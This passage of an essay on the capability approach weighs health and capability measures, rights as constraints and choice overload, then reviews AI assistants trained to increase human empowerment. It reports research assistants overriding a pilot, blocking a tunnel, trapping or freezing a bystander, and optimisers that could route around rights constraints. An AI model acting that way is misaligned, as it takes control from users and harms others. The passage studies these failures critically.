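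They illustrate the method with two invented treatments, each of which costs $1 million and helps 100 patients for a year. Treatment A improves autonomy by one level. Twenty patients start at level 1, the lowest, and 40 each at levels 2 and 3. Treatment B improves attachment by one level, with 40 patients starting at level 1, 40 at level 2 and 20 at level 3. The average gains per patient are:

| Measure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
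|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Full capability | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Sufficient capability, threshold at level 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sufficient capability, threshold at level 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

In this example, the switch from health to capability changes the choice, and the threshold only widens the gap. But the level of the threshold can also reverse a decision by itself. Suppose one treatment raises 100 people from level 2 to level 3 on attachment for a year, and another raises 50 people from level 1 to level 2. Using Mitchell and colleagues' values, with a threshold at level 3, the first treatment produces 10.9 years of sufficient capability and the second produces 7.1. With a threshold at level 2, the first produces none and the second produces 13.6 years. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting the threshold through discussions with the public or by statistical methods from poverty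 research, but they leave the choice open.

Their measure is also much further from Nussbaum's theory than its name suggests, because economists still add up the years and maximise the total. With the threshold at level 2, a person who goes from having a little love, friendship and support to having none loses 0.27 of a year of sufficient capability each year. Two people who go from no independence to being independent in a few things gain 0.35 between them. The total rises, so the exchange counts as an improvement, while Nussbaum would say it wrongs the person who loses all support. Mitchell, writing alone, argues that a sufficient capability objective may deal with efficiency and fairness together. The objective gives more weight to people at the bottom than a plain total would, but it doesn't protect any particular person.

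### Heroin treatment and official guidance

Goranitis, Coast and colleagues (2017) used data from a pilot trial of treatment for heroin addiction to see whether the choice of objective matters with real patients (*Maximizing Health or Sufficient Capability in Economic Evaluation*). The trial had 83 participants who had been taking a prescribed substitute such as methadone for at least a year but were still using heroin (Day, Copello and colleagues, 2018, *A pilot feasibility randomised controlled trial of an adjunct brief social network intervention*). Thirty continued with their usual care. Another 26 were also offered four sessions that tried to involve friends and family in their recovery, and 27 were offered four sessions on setting personal goals.

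Goranitis and colleagues estimated the costs of each treatment and its benefits in QALYs, years of full capability and years of sufficient capability. Comparing the results for QALYs and full capability shows the effect of changing what is measured, and comparing full with sufficient capability shows the effect of adding a threshold. They concluded that different measures and decision rules could lead to opposing treatment recommendations.

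The trial was small, however, and Day and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in heroin use or any other outcome. Participants attended only 44 per cent of their sessions, and the researchers followed up 70 of the 83 after a year. An economic evaluation usually recommends whichever treatment has the best estimated balance of costs and benefits, even if the differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that the choice of objective affects the recommendation than that either therapy works.

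Health and capability sometimes change together and sometimes move in opposite directions. *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions*, a 2019 review, found ten evaluations that had used a capability questionnaire. In studies of visual impairment and schizophrenia, the changes in health and capability were nearly identical. In a study of diabetic foot ulcers, QALYs fell while capability rose, and the reverse happened in a study of declining health among older people.

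None of the ten evaluations used capability as its main outcome, and it is still secondary in newer work. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, published in March 2026, reports a trial with lonely and isolated people. The trial used QALYs for its main economic analysis and years of sufficient capability as a secondary outcome, with the threshold for sufficient capability set at level 3 on all five questions.

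Official bodies have been cautious too. According to *ICECAP-O, the current state of play*, a review of the questionnaire's version for older people, the Dutch Zorginstituut recommends using ICECAP alongside a standard health questionnaire to evaluate long-term care. Mitchell and colleagues report that NICE has recommended capability measures for social care. These recommendations add capabilities to the information decision makers consider, which is a much smaller step than making sufficient capability the objective.

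### Freedoms that cannot coexist

All these rules start with a separate score for each person. But one person's options can depend on what others choose, a problem that Basu raised in 1987. The siblings whose family could afford higher education for only one of them are an example. Basu and López-Calva illustrate the problem with a party for a hundred guests in a room with ten chairs. Most guests prefer to stand, so one chair stays empty, and it seems right to say that every guest is free to sit. They then imagine a hundred passengers in a railway carriage with ten seats. One seat again stays empty, but only because everyone is too polite to take it. Many passengers would like to sit, and it would be wrong to say that all of them are free to. Counting seats and people would not distinguish the two cases.

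The county would face this problem if its evening class had one place left. Peter could take it if Maya didn't, and Maya could take it if Peter didn't. A surveyor who considered them separately would record that each could go to the class or stay at home. Combining their two sets gives four possibilities:

(class, class), (class, home), (home, class), (home, home)

Only the last three can happen. A score that adds up individual capabilities would still count two opportunities to attend, and an optimiser could raise that score by advertising the same place to more people.

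The county could count only what each person can do regardless of what others choose. Neither Peter nor Maya would then count as able to attend, although one of them clearly could. This would also rule out capabilities that depend on cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Solava Ibrahim's argument that people can have friendship, assembly and political speech only in collaboration with others. Alternatively, the county could evaluate all the combinations that are jointly possible. That would describe the situation accurately, but the county would still not know how much capability belongs to Peter and how much to Maya, which it needs to know to apply a distribution rule. Basu and López-Calva think that evaluators may have to rely on achieved functionings for now, even though these don't show whether a person chose them or was compelled.

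Interdependence also weakens one of the formal arguments for leximin. Herrero proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies six conditions, given her way of measuring capability. One condition is that if some people leave and take their goods, everyone else should receive what they received before. Basu and López-Calva question this condition because it suggests that people have no effect on one another.

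They also describe a model by the economist Anthony Atkinson in which one group's success reduces what others can do. Suppose that workers' earnings are spread evenly between 100 and 200, and that a bicycle raises anyone's earnings by half because it lets them reach a better-paid job. Each bicycle costs 40 to make. With competition the price falls to 40, and everybody buys one, since even the lowest earner gains 50. A single seller does best by charging the average of the production cost and what a bicycle is worth to the highest earner:

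p = (40 + 0.5 × 200) / 2 = 70

Only workers who earn at least 140 now buy a bicycle. If the highest earnings rise to 300, with the others still spread evenly below them, the price rises to 95 and the cut-off to 190. A worker who earns 150 can no longer afford a bicycle worth buying, even though the worker's earnings and the cost of making a bicycle haven't changed. A county that ignored all gains above its threshold would therefore miss one way people fall below it.

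## What more options cannot capture: rights, process and the use of freedom

Suppose the county overcame all these difficulties, so that its score covered every capability that matters, the weights and figures were right, and everybody accepted the rule for sharing. Several philosophers, including Sen, would still object to running the county by that score. They think it also matters how people come to have their options and what they do with them.

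### Fair treatment

Sen separates two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person is able to achieve, and the process aspect concerns how things come about, including whether anyone forces her. In his example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she would have chosen, but they still violate the process aspect of her freedom. If they instead make her stay in and polish other people's shoes, she clearly loses opportunity as well.

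A defender of the score can reply that capability sets already cover the first case. The order shrinks Natasha's set to a single evening, just as the threat to stop benefits shrank the sets of people who attended classes. Sen partly agrees, because he thinks a plausible account of opportunity can give weight to having options and choosing freely.

This reply works less well for the right to a fair trial. Sen thinks that sentencing someone without a proper trial can violate human rights whatever a fair trial would have decided. Someone making this reply could add the ability to answer the charge to the list of capabilities. But a fair trial also needs a judge who has not taken a bribe, which is a fact about the judge rather than about what the defendant can do or be.

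Sen's harsher example is medical care, where women tend to live longer than men if both receive the same care. Suppose women in the county can expect to live to 84 and men to 80, and that moving some doctors' time from women to men would bring both to 82. Anyone who cared only about equality in the capability to live a long life would make this change, as would a county that followed leximin. A county that maximised the total would be indifferent. Sen objects to the change because women would get less attention than men for the same health problems. He thinks this kind of fairness can reasonably override equality of capability.

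The example is awkward for anyone who wants to spend more on Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, than on Owen. Male biology also seems to be a conversion factor, so they must explain why it doesn't justify extra spending on men. One answer is that Ruth's adaptations meet a need that Owen does not have, whereas a woman and a man with pneumonia have the same need. That seems right, but it is a principle about how to treat people with equal needs, and measuring their capabilities would not produce it.

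Sen therefore gives capabilities a limited place in a theory of justice. He would use them to replace primary goods in Rawls's difference principle, which deals with how advantages should be distributed, but not to replace the principles that protect liberty and keep jobs and offices open to everyone.

### Promoting and honouring

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting privacy means acting so that there is as much of it as possible, while honouring it means respecting other people's privacy in one's own conduct, even if there is less privacy overall as a result. A county that maximises capabilities is promoting them, and may have to violate one person's freedom to do so.

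Sen gave an example in 1982. Donna learns that a racist gang plans to beat up her friend Ali that evening, and the police do not believe her. She can find out where Ali is only by breaking into the room of his business contact, Charles, and reading a message on the desk. Charles is away, and he is secretive and would hate anyone to look through his papers.

Breaking in raises the total, since Ali would lose far more from the beating than Charles would from the intrusion. But a rule of maximising the total would also allow break-ins for much less serious reasons. Suppose Charles's papers could also help the county improve a bus timetable, and that breaking in for either purpose would add 3 points of capability after subtracting his loss.

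Sen proposed a middle position called a goal rights system, which counts the fulfilment and violation of rights when judging how good an outcome is. For example, the county could deduct 5 points for an invasion of privacy and 20 for an assault. Breaking in for the timetable then scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the county should leave the papers alone. Breaking in to warn Ali scores 3 − 5 + 20 = 18, because it also prevents an assault.

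| Rule | Improving the timetable | Warning Ali |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total capability | Break in | Break in |
| Goal rights system | Stay out | Break in |
| Never invade privacy | Stay out | Stay out |

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a position like the last one. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. Under a goal rights system without such limits, it could be right for an official to punish an innocent man to calm a mob, if the mob would otherwise kill enough people.

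Sen objects that strict constraints require Donna to leave Ali to his beating, and it is hard to believe that she should. It is also hard to accept that the official should punish the innocent man. Sen partly answers that case by letting the evaluation of an outcome depend on the evaluator's position in it, so an official can count an injustice he commits as worse than one he fails to prevent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Sen's wider view "comprehensive consequentialism" because it judges actions by both their consequences and the principles they respect.

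Nussbaum's thresholds are closer to constraints, because each person is entitled to reach them. Robeyns quotes her as writing that the central capabilities "may not be infringed upon to pursue other types of social advantage". This rules out breaking in for the timetable, provided that Charles's privacy falls under one of her ten headings. It does not settle Donna's case, because each side has an entitlement at stake.

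### Writing a constraint into an objective

Someone designing an optimiser might think this whole dispute is unnecessary, because any constraint can become part of an objective. Let T(a) be the total capability that results from action a, and let h describe the circumstances, including who is acting and what has happened before. Then define a new score:

W(a, h) = T(a) if a is permissible in h, and −∞ if it is not

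As long as at least one action is permissible, a system that maximises W will choose the best permissible action. This definition of W works for both Nozick's constraints and Sen's goal rights system.

The reply correctly shows that a maximiser need not violate rights. It also resembles Sen's treatment of fasting, which includes the available options in the description of the act. But W no longer measures capability. Its rights come from a list of permissible actions that somebody drew up beforehand, and that list does not depend on T. The same method could turn an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on wearing hats on Tuesdays, into an objective, so it gives no reason to think that a concern for capabilities includes a concern for rights.

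A score of −∞ for violating rights would be hard to use in practice, because almost any action has some small chance of violating somebody's rights. The expected score of nearly every action would be −∞, and the system could not choose between them. Designers could instead allow a small risk, such as one in a thousand for each decision, but a system that made 100,000 decisions a year at that limit would violate rights about 100 times a year.

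A finite penalty avoids this problem but lets a large enough gain override the right. With a penalty of 5, anybody may break into Charles's room for a timetable worth 6 points, though not for one worth 3. Small gains to many people can add up to more than the penalty. If 10,000 passengers each gained a thousandth of a point, the total would be 10.

The wording of the constraint matters too. If the designers count only violations that the system commits itself, it could pay a contractor to break in, or persuade Charles to sign a consent form that he does not understand. If they tell it to minimise its own violations over time, it has a reason to commit one today to avoid committing two next year, which someone who honours privacy would refuse to do. Designers could forbid each of these moves, but only if they thought of it first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes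 suggests that the system may give up whatever the definition of a violation leaves out.

### Choosing for other people, and letting others choose

Sen also applies his contrast between fasting and starving to Gandhi, who fasted during India's struggle for independence. Gandhi fasted to change British policy rather than for his own good, and was ready to harm himself to do it.

In his Dewey Lectures, given in 1984 and published in 1985, Sen called this side of a person "agency". The think tank ODI describes it as relating to the goals that a person values and has reason to pursue, rather than to her own physical and mental well-being. More opportunity to pursue those goals can leave someone worse off. If Owen inherits money and uses it to work unpaid in a refugee camp, he has more freedom as an agent but may well have a harder life.

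A score based on capabilities handles this better than one based on health or happiness, because Owen keeps the capability to live comfortably while choosing not to. But it may still leave out what he was trying to achieve. Any clean water the refugees get would count towards their scores, not his. If the county could supply the water more cheaply by hiring an engineer and stopping Owen from going, doing so would raise the total, but he would have to give up the one thing he wanted to do with his life.

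Helping people directly is also different from helping them act for themselves. Suppose Maya and some other parents start a campaign for a crèche at the evening classes. The county could publish its budget, hold a meeting and let them make their case, or an official could quietly open the crèche before they do. Maya can go to class either way, but her own efforts help bring this about only in the first case.

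One objection is that most people would rather have the crèche than the campaign, and nobody wants to campaign daily for clean drinking water. Sen accepts much of this. He distinguishes control, where a person makes the decisions herself, from effective power, where others arrange things as she would have chosen. He counts both as freedom, and a modern society could hardly function if only control counted.

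In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Wall imagines someone who has only effective power. She always gets what she would choose if she had the choice, but she never controls whether she gets it. Her life suits her, but she has no part in shaping it. In another example, a person deliberates over several options, picks the best, and later learns that it was the only one she ever had. She would have made the same decision if the other options had been real, but she judges that something significant was missing.

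A good capability measure would detect the fake options, because a capability is a real opportunity. It would be less able to detect the problem in the first person's case if the official who arranges everything for her would also let her have any alternative she wanted. Those alternatives are then open to her in one sense, but only while the official keeps consulting her wishes or guesses them correctly.

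### When another option is a burden

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" that people can't always ignore the options they don't want, as those who favor offering more options usually assume. Finding out about options and comparing them takes time and effort, and some decisions are painful to face at all.

One of Dworkin's cases, discussed in Green's Pomona College course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, is prenatal testing. Tests can tell parents that a fetus has a condition such as Down's syndrome, and where abortion is legal, they can then decide whether to end the pregnancy. They may have to weigh their family's suffering against the value of a life and their picture of themselves as generous people. Someone who finds that decision terrifying cannot avoid it by ignoring the test, because continuing the pregnancy is now a decision too.

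Parents who can make the decision also become responsible for it. Now that the test exists, other people can ask the parents of a disabled child why they did not take it, or why they went ahead. Green's students added that the parents might come under pressure from both directions, and that society might become less willing to share the costs of a child whose parents had a choice. A student in another class at Pomona College gave a milder example of pressure to conform, arguing that a liberal policy on alcohol can make students who would rather not drink feel that they must.

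Dworkin made a related criticism of Rawls, who assumed that people would want the most extensive liberty available because they could always decline to use it. But everyone else gets the same liberty, as Green's 2012 notes, *Dworkin on choice*, explain. Even if I never pollute a river, I can have good reason not to want everyone to be free to do so.

A capability theorist can answer that these are not cases where a bigger set is worse. Before the test, the parents could have the child without anyone holding them responsible for it. The test gives them new combinations but removes that one. In Sen's notation for fasting, x/S has become x/T. On this description, Dworkin has shown that adding an option often changes the others.

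This is a good defence of capability sets, and it explains why a general rule in favour of more options is so risky. To know whether the test left the parents better off, the county would have to value what they lost as well as what they gained. Many parents want the test and would be angry if the county withheld it to spare them a decision. Dworkin argues that more choice is not always better, which is a much weaker claim than that people usually have too much.

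### Evidence on choice overload

Psychologists have tested a stronger claim, that large numbers of options often put people off choosing or leave them less satisfied. Research on this "choice overload" grew rapidly after 2000, when Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment with jam in a Californian supermarket. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, 60 per cent of passers-by stopped at a table with 24 jams, and 3 per cent of those who stopped bought some. At a table with six jams, 40 per cent stopped and 30 per cent of them bought some. That is about 18 buyers per thousand passers-by at the large table and 120 at the small one.

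Other researchers have struggled to get the same result. *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* reports three replications, in the field and in the laboratory, that found no effect among 850 participants in total. Research Live's *New frontiers* describes a 2008 attempt with jam in an upscale German supermarket, possibly one of those three, that also found no effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero.

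An average effect near zero could mean that the number of options makes no difference, or that having more options helps in some conditions and harms in others. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, support the second interpretation. They found a significant overall effect once they accounted for conditions such as how hard the task is, how complex the set of options is, how certain people are of their preferences, and whether they intend to buy or are only browsing.

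Simonsohn and colleagues were less convinced, because journals are more likely to publish significant results. They divided Scheibehenne's collection into studies where more choice seemed to help and studies where it seemed to harm, then examined the significant p-values in each group. A real effect should produce many very small p-values rather than an even spread up to the usual limit of 0.05. In the studies where choice seemed harmful, correcting for selective publication reduced the average harm from 0.30 standard deviations to 0.07. The benefits in the other studies held up. The estimate of harm was too imprecise to confirm choice overload or rule it out.

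Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, think the conflict between experiments is evidence that overload exists. Suppose satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls at the same rate. An experiment that compares 6 options with 24 will show no difference if the peak is at 15, harm from more choice if it is at 10, and a benefit if it is at 20. They argue that the published results fit a curve of this general kind whose peak moves with the circumstances, and that a steady rise or fall could not produce the same pattern.

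*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment in which researchers varied the number of personalised recommendations shown to 1.6 million customers of the retailer Alibaba. Here too, customers became more likely to buy something as the number of recommendations rose, up to a point, and then less likely.

This evidence makes it likely that overload happens in some settings, but it does not show that people in rich countries have too many options in general. Most of the studies involve shopping, and a shop can often solve the problem by sorting its shelves. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises appeared more likely to do one than people offered a single exercise, and they were more satisfied with their decision.

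Dworkin's case does not depend on any of this, since a prenatal decision can be so hard because there are only two options. Barry Schwartz, the psychologist who popularised choice overload in *The Paradox of Choice*, uses Sen to argue that choice among goods and services may add little to the freedom that matters. Capability theorists can agree, since they already give little weight to having one more brand of washing powder to choose from.

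### Giving options up

To live one of the lives in her capability set, a person has to give up the others. Foster's graduate, Jill, cannot train as an engineer and keep every other career open. Suppose an adviser scores her each year by the number of careers she could still enter. Her score is five while she waits and falls to one when she starts training. An adviser who looked only at the current year's score would tell her to wait every year, until she was too old to train for any career.

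A more far-sighted adviser would anticipate this and compare whole lives from the start. Jill had five careers to choose from, and choosing engineering does not mean that she had fewer. Comparing whole lives is closer to Sen's definition of a capability set. The problem arises when an adviser scores people again after every decision, because each use of their freedom then counts as a loss. An optimiser that acts from day to day will rescore people in this way unless its designers prevent it.

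Parenthood is a harder case than a career because a parent cannot undo the choice. A rule that always protected future options would discourage having children, as well as taking monastic vows, starting long apprenticeships and making most promises.

Wall argues that people have an interest in being able to restrict their own future options, because binding commitments are one important way of leading a life on one's own terms. The ability to make such commitments is therefore itself a capability. Some opportunities would not exist without it. A bank, for example, will lend Maya the money for a house only if she gives up the option of walking away from the debt.

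Wall contrasts egalitarian marriage with the polygamous marriages that John Stuart Mill criticised but believed women entered freely. Both kinds of marriage close off options, but Wall thinks only the polygamous ones leave women with too few to keep directing their own lives. He concludes that people should be free to make commitments that reduce their options, as long as they keep an adequate range.

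This answers the charge that valuing capabilities must mean opposing commitment. But a maximiser could still discourage commitment, because having the capability to commit is different from using it. If the county's score counts being able to marry, it goes up when the county opens a registry office. It may go down when a couple gets married there, since they can no longer marry anyone else. If it does, an optimiser would score higher by keeping people able to marry but unmarried. To avoid that, the county would have to count marriages as well as the opportunity to marry, which means including functionings in the score. Capability theories can do this, but someone then has to decide which functionings to count, and Carter's objection to steering people towards approved lives applies again.

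People who have made a commitment may also want protection from other options. Wall gives the extreme example of the Sirens, whose song no sailor could resist. Weaker temptations can still draw people away from plans they care about, so adding an attractive option may make someone less able to live on her own terms. But people need to encounter new possibilities to revise their plans. If the county hid every other career from Jill once she had started her training, she would probably finish it, and she would never find out whether she would rather have taught.

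## Training AI assistants to increase a person's control

Since 2005, AI researchers have had a measure called empowerment, which is close to counting the options a person still has, such as the careers open to her. In everyday speech, empowerment means helping people take charge of their lives, but the technical version is an amount of information. A computer can estimate it without knowing what anyone wants, which makes it an attractive objective for an AI assistant, and several groups of researchers have trained assistants to increase it.

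### Control measured in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a single goal that would suit any animal or robot, so that designers would not need a new one for each task. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person for much the same reason: each gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello similarly realised that having more moves available usually helps.

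Counting available actions would be too crude, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure from the theory of communication. They treated an agent as a sender that transmits a sequence of n actions, A, and picks up a signal, S, through its own sensors n steps later. The mutual information between the two is

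I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) is the uncertainty about S in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the actions. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the highest value that any pattern of choice, p(a), could give:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

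Suppose Nora stands in a hall with four doors that lead to four different rooms. If she picks each door equally often, her choice determines which of the four rooms she enters, and each is equally likely, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, she can reach only three rooms, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. This figure assumes she visits each room a third of the time, because the formula uses the pattern of choices that gives the most bits. Picking each door equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because she would be in the shared room half the time.

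The measure also depends on reliability. Suppose there are only two doors, and a faulty corridor sends Nora to the wrong room one time in ten. Her empowerment is then 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the corridor sends her to a room at random, her empowerment is zero, although she could still end up in either one. This makes empowerment a better measure than a count of the places a person might reach.

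But suppose one of the four rooms has no heating and smells of drains. Nora still has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as if the room were pleasant, and bricking it up would reduce her empowerment by 0.42 bits. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) repeat an earlier observation that when nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach. In that case, it is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule applied to states of the world.

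Unlike a theory that evaluates capability sets, empowerment doesn't weight states by their worth or list which ones matter. It does depend on people's bodies and surroundings, since Ruth can reach fewer places from the foot of a staircase than Owen can. But it doesn't measure whether she can turn those places, or anything else, into functionings that she values. For example, one ballot hardly ever changes who wins a large election, so if the state records only the winner, the right to vote adds almost nothing to Nora's empowerment. If the state also records the mark on her ballot paper, a choice between two candidates adds at most one bit, the same as a choice between two colours of bus.

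Somebody therefore has to decide what a state includes. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same to someone who only looks at the page, but different to someone who also feels the hand move. They chose to count only what the agent's own sensors detect. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes this as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". A robot could raise its score on this measure by standing in front of a mirror, where every movement changes what it sees. Later researchers have mostly used states of the world instead, which avoids the mirror problem, but the programmer still has to decide which details to include, such as the colour of a bus.

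### Early assistants

In 2020, Du and colleagues trained an assistant to increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. They estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how spread out the final states were. In a simple grid, the assistant could move blocks out of a person's way without knowing where the person was going. They also tried empowerment in a co-pilot for a Moon-landing game. With a modest weight on empowerment, the co-pilot helped people land by steadying the craft. When the weight was too high, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one that has landed.

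Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure of choice, based on how many states another player could reach. Their assistant learned to open a door for the player. It also learned to move out of a tunnel that led to a reward, if it planned far enough ahead. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel because entering would temporarily leave the player with fewer moves.

These methods worked less well in larger worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the maximum in the formula with the mutual information in the person's actual behaviour, called effective empowerment. An assistant can estimate this by watching what people do. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. In these tests,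 a program that imitated human play took the place of the person.

The change makes the measure easier to calculate but less like a measure of capability. If Nora always uses the same door, her effective empowerment is zero even when all four are open. With such a measure, it would be hard to distinguish Peter, who chooses to skip the evening class, from Maya, who can't go.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and people can eventually reach any state. Myers and colleagues warn that such an assistant might hinder people from having children, because a family with a baby has fewer choices of holiday.

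### Completing only the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a person types. They wanted to fix a common problem: a suggestion starts well but goes on to include a decision the programmer would have made differently. She accepts the whole block and then has to find and correct the wrong part.

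To train the assistant, they took finished programs and cut each one at a random point. The assistant learned to continue with the text that really came next, but only for as long as a language model found that text predictable. Programs consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a program cut after n tokens, the training example contains the largest number of further tokens, i, for which

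−log₂ π(next i tokens | first n tokens) < η

The function π is the probability that the model assigns to the continuation, and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. The condition requires the whole continuation to have a probability above 2^(−η), which is about 80 per cent when η is 0.32. Suppose the model assigns the next four tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.34. Only the last is below 0.80, so the example stops after three tokens, and the assistant learns to leave the fourth to the programmer.

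The connection with empowerment is that typing something everyone could have predicted gives a person almost no influence over the finished program. The mutual information between her next token and the later text can't be higher than the uncertainty about that token:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

By completing the predictable text, the assistant may bring the user to a point where her own choice makes more difference. The inequality guarantees that predictable tokens have little influence, but not that unpredictable ones have much. For example, the model may be unable to guess whether she will name a variable "total" or "result", so the assistant will stop for her to decide even though nothing depends on the choice.

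The training method teaches a model to imitate text up to a cut-off chosen using the theory of empowerment. It therefore doesn't maximise anybody's empowerment directly, and it is probably safer than the hovering co-pilot because the assistant never searches for new ways to keep someone's options open.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with larger language models playing the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add some code of its own. The researchers used 554 competitive programming problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They compared the trained assistants with alternatives that included untrained versions of the same assistants, some with a limit on suggestion length, and assistants trained on continuations of a fixed length.

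| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Correct with empowerment training | Correct with best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method came first in all six comparisons, and only its lead of two percentage points for Qwen3 8B is small enough to be chance. Ellis and colleagues' headline figure, an average improvement of 192 per cent over an assistant trained on fixed lengths, is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Those give an average of about 117 per cent with the Gemma programmer and 98 per cent with the Llama one. One pairing of assistant and programmer improved by about 191 per cent, which may be the source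 of the headline figure.

The results also show why it isn't enough to count how often people accept suggestions. With the Llama programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than the empowerment assistants did, but fewer of the resulting programs worked.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each person tried one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from them and the researchers. One was an empowerment assistant with η raised to 4, a much looser threshold that had done well in a pilot study. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

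Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more, a result unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The keystroke records fit the main result:

| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
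| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants. The untrained assistant made many more suggestions, so each person accepted about 21 from it and only 17 from the empowerment assistant. The empowerment assistant's benefit seems to have been fewer interruptions and less to clean up. That is an improvement, but a simpler rule that made suggestions shorter and rarer might have achieved some of it, and Ellis and colleagues did not test such a rule. They also report what people preferred and typed, not whether they finished with better programs.

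People's preferences are a weak guide to what increases their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimised for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment, in the everyday sense.

Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that act on a person's behalf whenever they can predict what that person would do. Relying on predictability is riskier for these assistants than it is in coding. If Nora has voted for the same party at every election, her vote is easy to predict, but an assistant that filled in her ballot would take away something important. With a fixed predictability threshold, assistants would also make more and more of people's decisions as models get better at predicting them.

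### The person the assistant isn't helping

An assistant can increase one person's control by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. The assistant may do this without knowing the team's plans or aiming to obstruct them.

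In the 2026 version of their work, they measured how often this happens in a small simulated world. A user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes in the way. Each earns a point for reaching their own goal square and then gets a new one. The assistant works only for the user. Depending on its objective, it either learns to raise her empowerment or infers her goal and helps her reach it.

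Yang and colleagues gave the assistant four levels of ability and generated 100 random layouts for each. At the lowest level, it occupies a square and can push the boxes next to it. At the second, it can also pull them. At the third, it has no body and can move any box on the grid. At the highest, it can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

The estimate of a person's empowerment came from simulating each possible first move, followed by random moves, and recording how much the first move affected where the person was after three steps. A bystander counted as disempowered if this estimate was lower, over a whole run, than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

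| Assistant's ability | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost control, and most have a standard error of four or five percentage points. The two objectives give similar results for the weaker assistants, but among the stronger ones, an assistant that maximises empowerment does much less damage. A more capable assistant does not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

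In the worst layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. It did this when maximising empowerment but not when pursuing the user's inferred goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow gap and stayed in it, blocking the way. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. An assistant that could have moved the box from anywhere left it there, since freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

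The assistant that inferred the user's goal produced the highest figure in the table because it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that might interfere with the user's progress. The other assistant had less to gain from stopping those movements because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If this is right, the low figure of 27 per cent is due in large part to how the programmers estimated empowerment, and not to any concern for bystanders in the objective.

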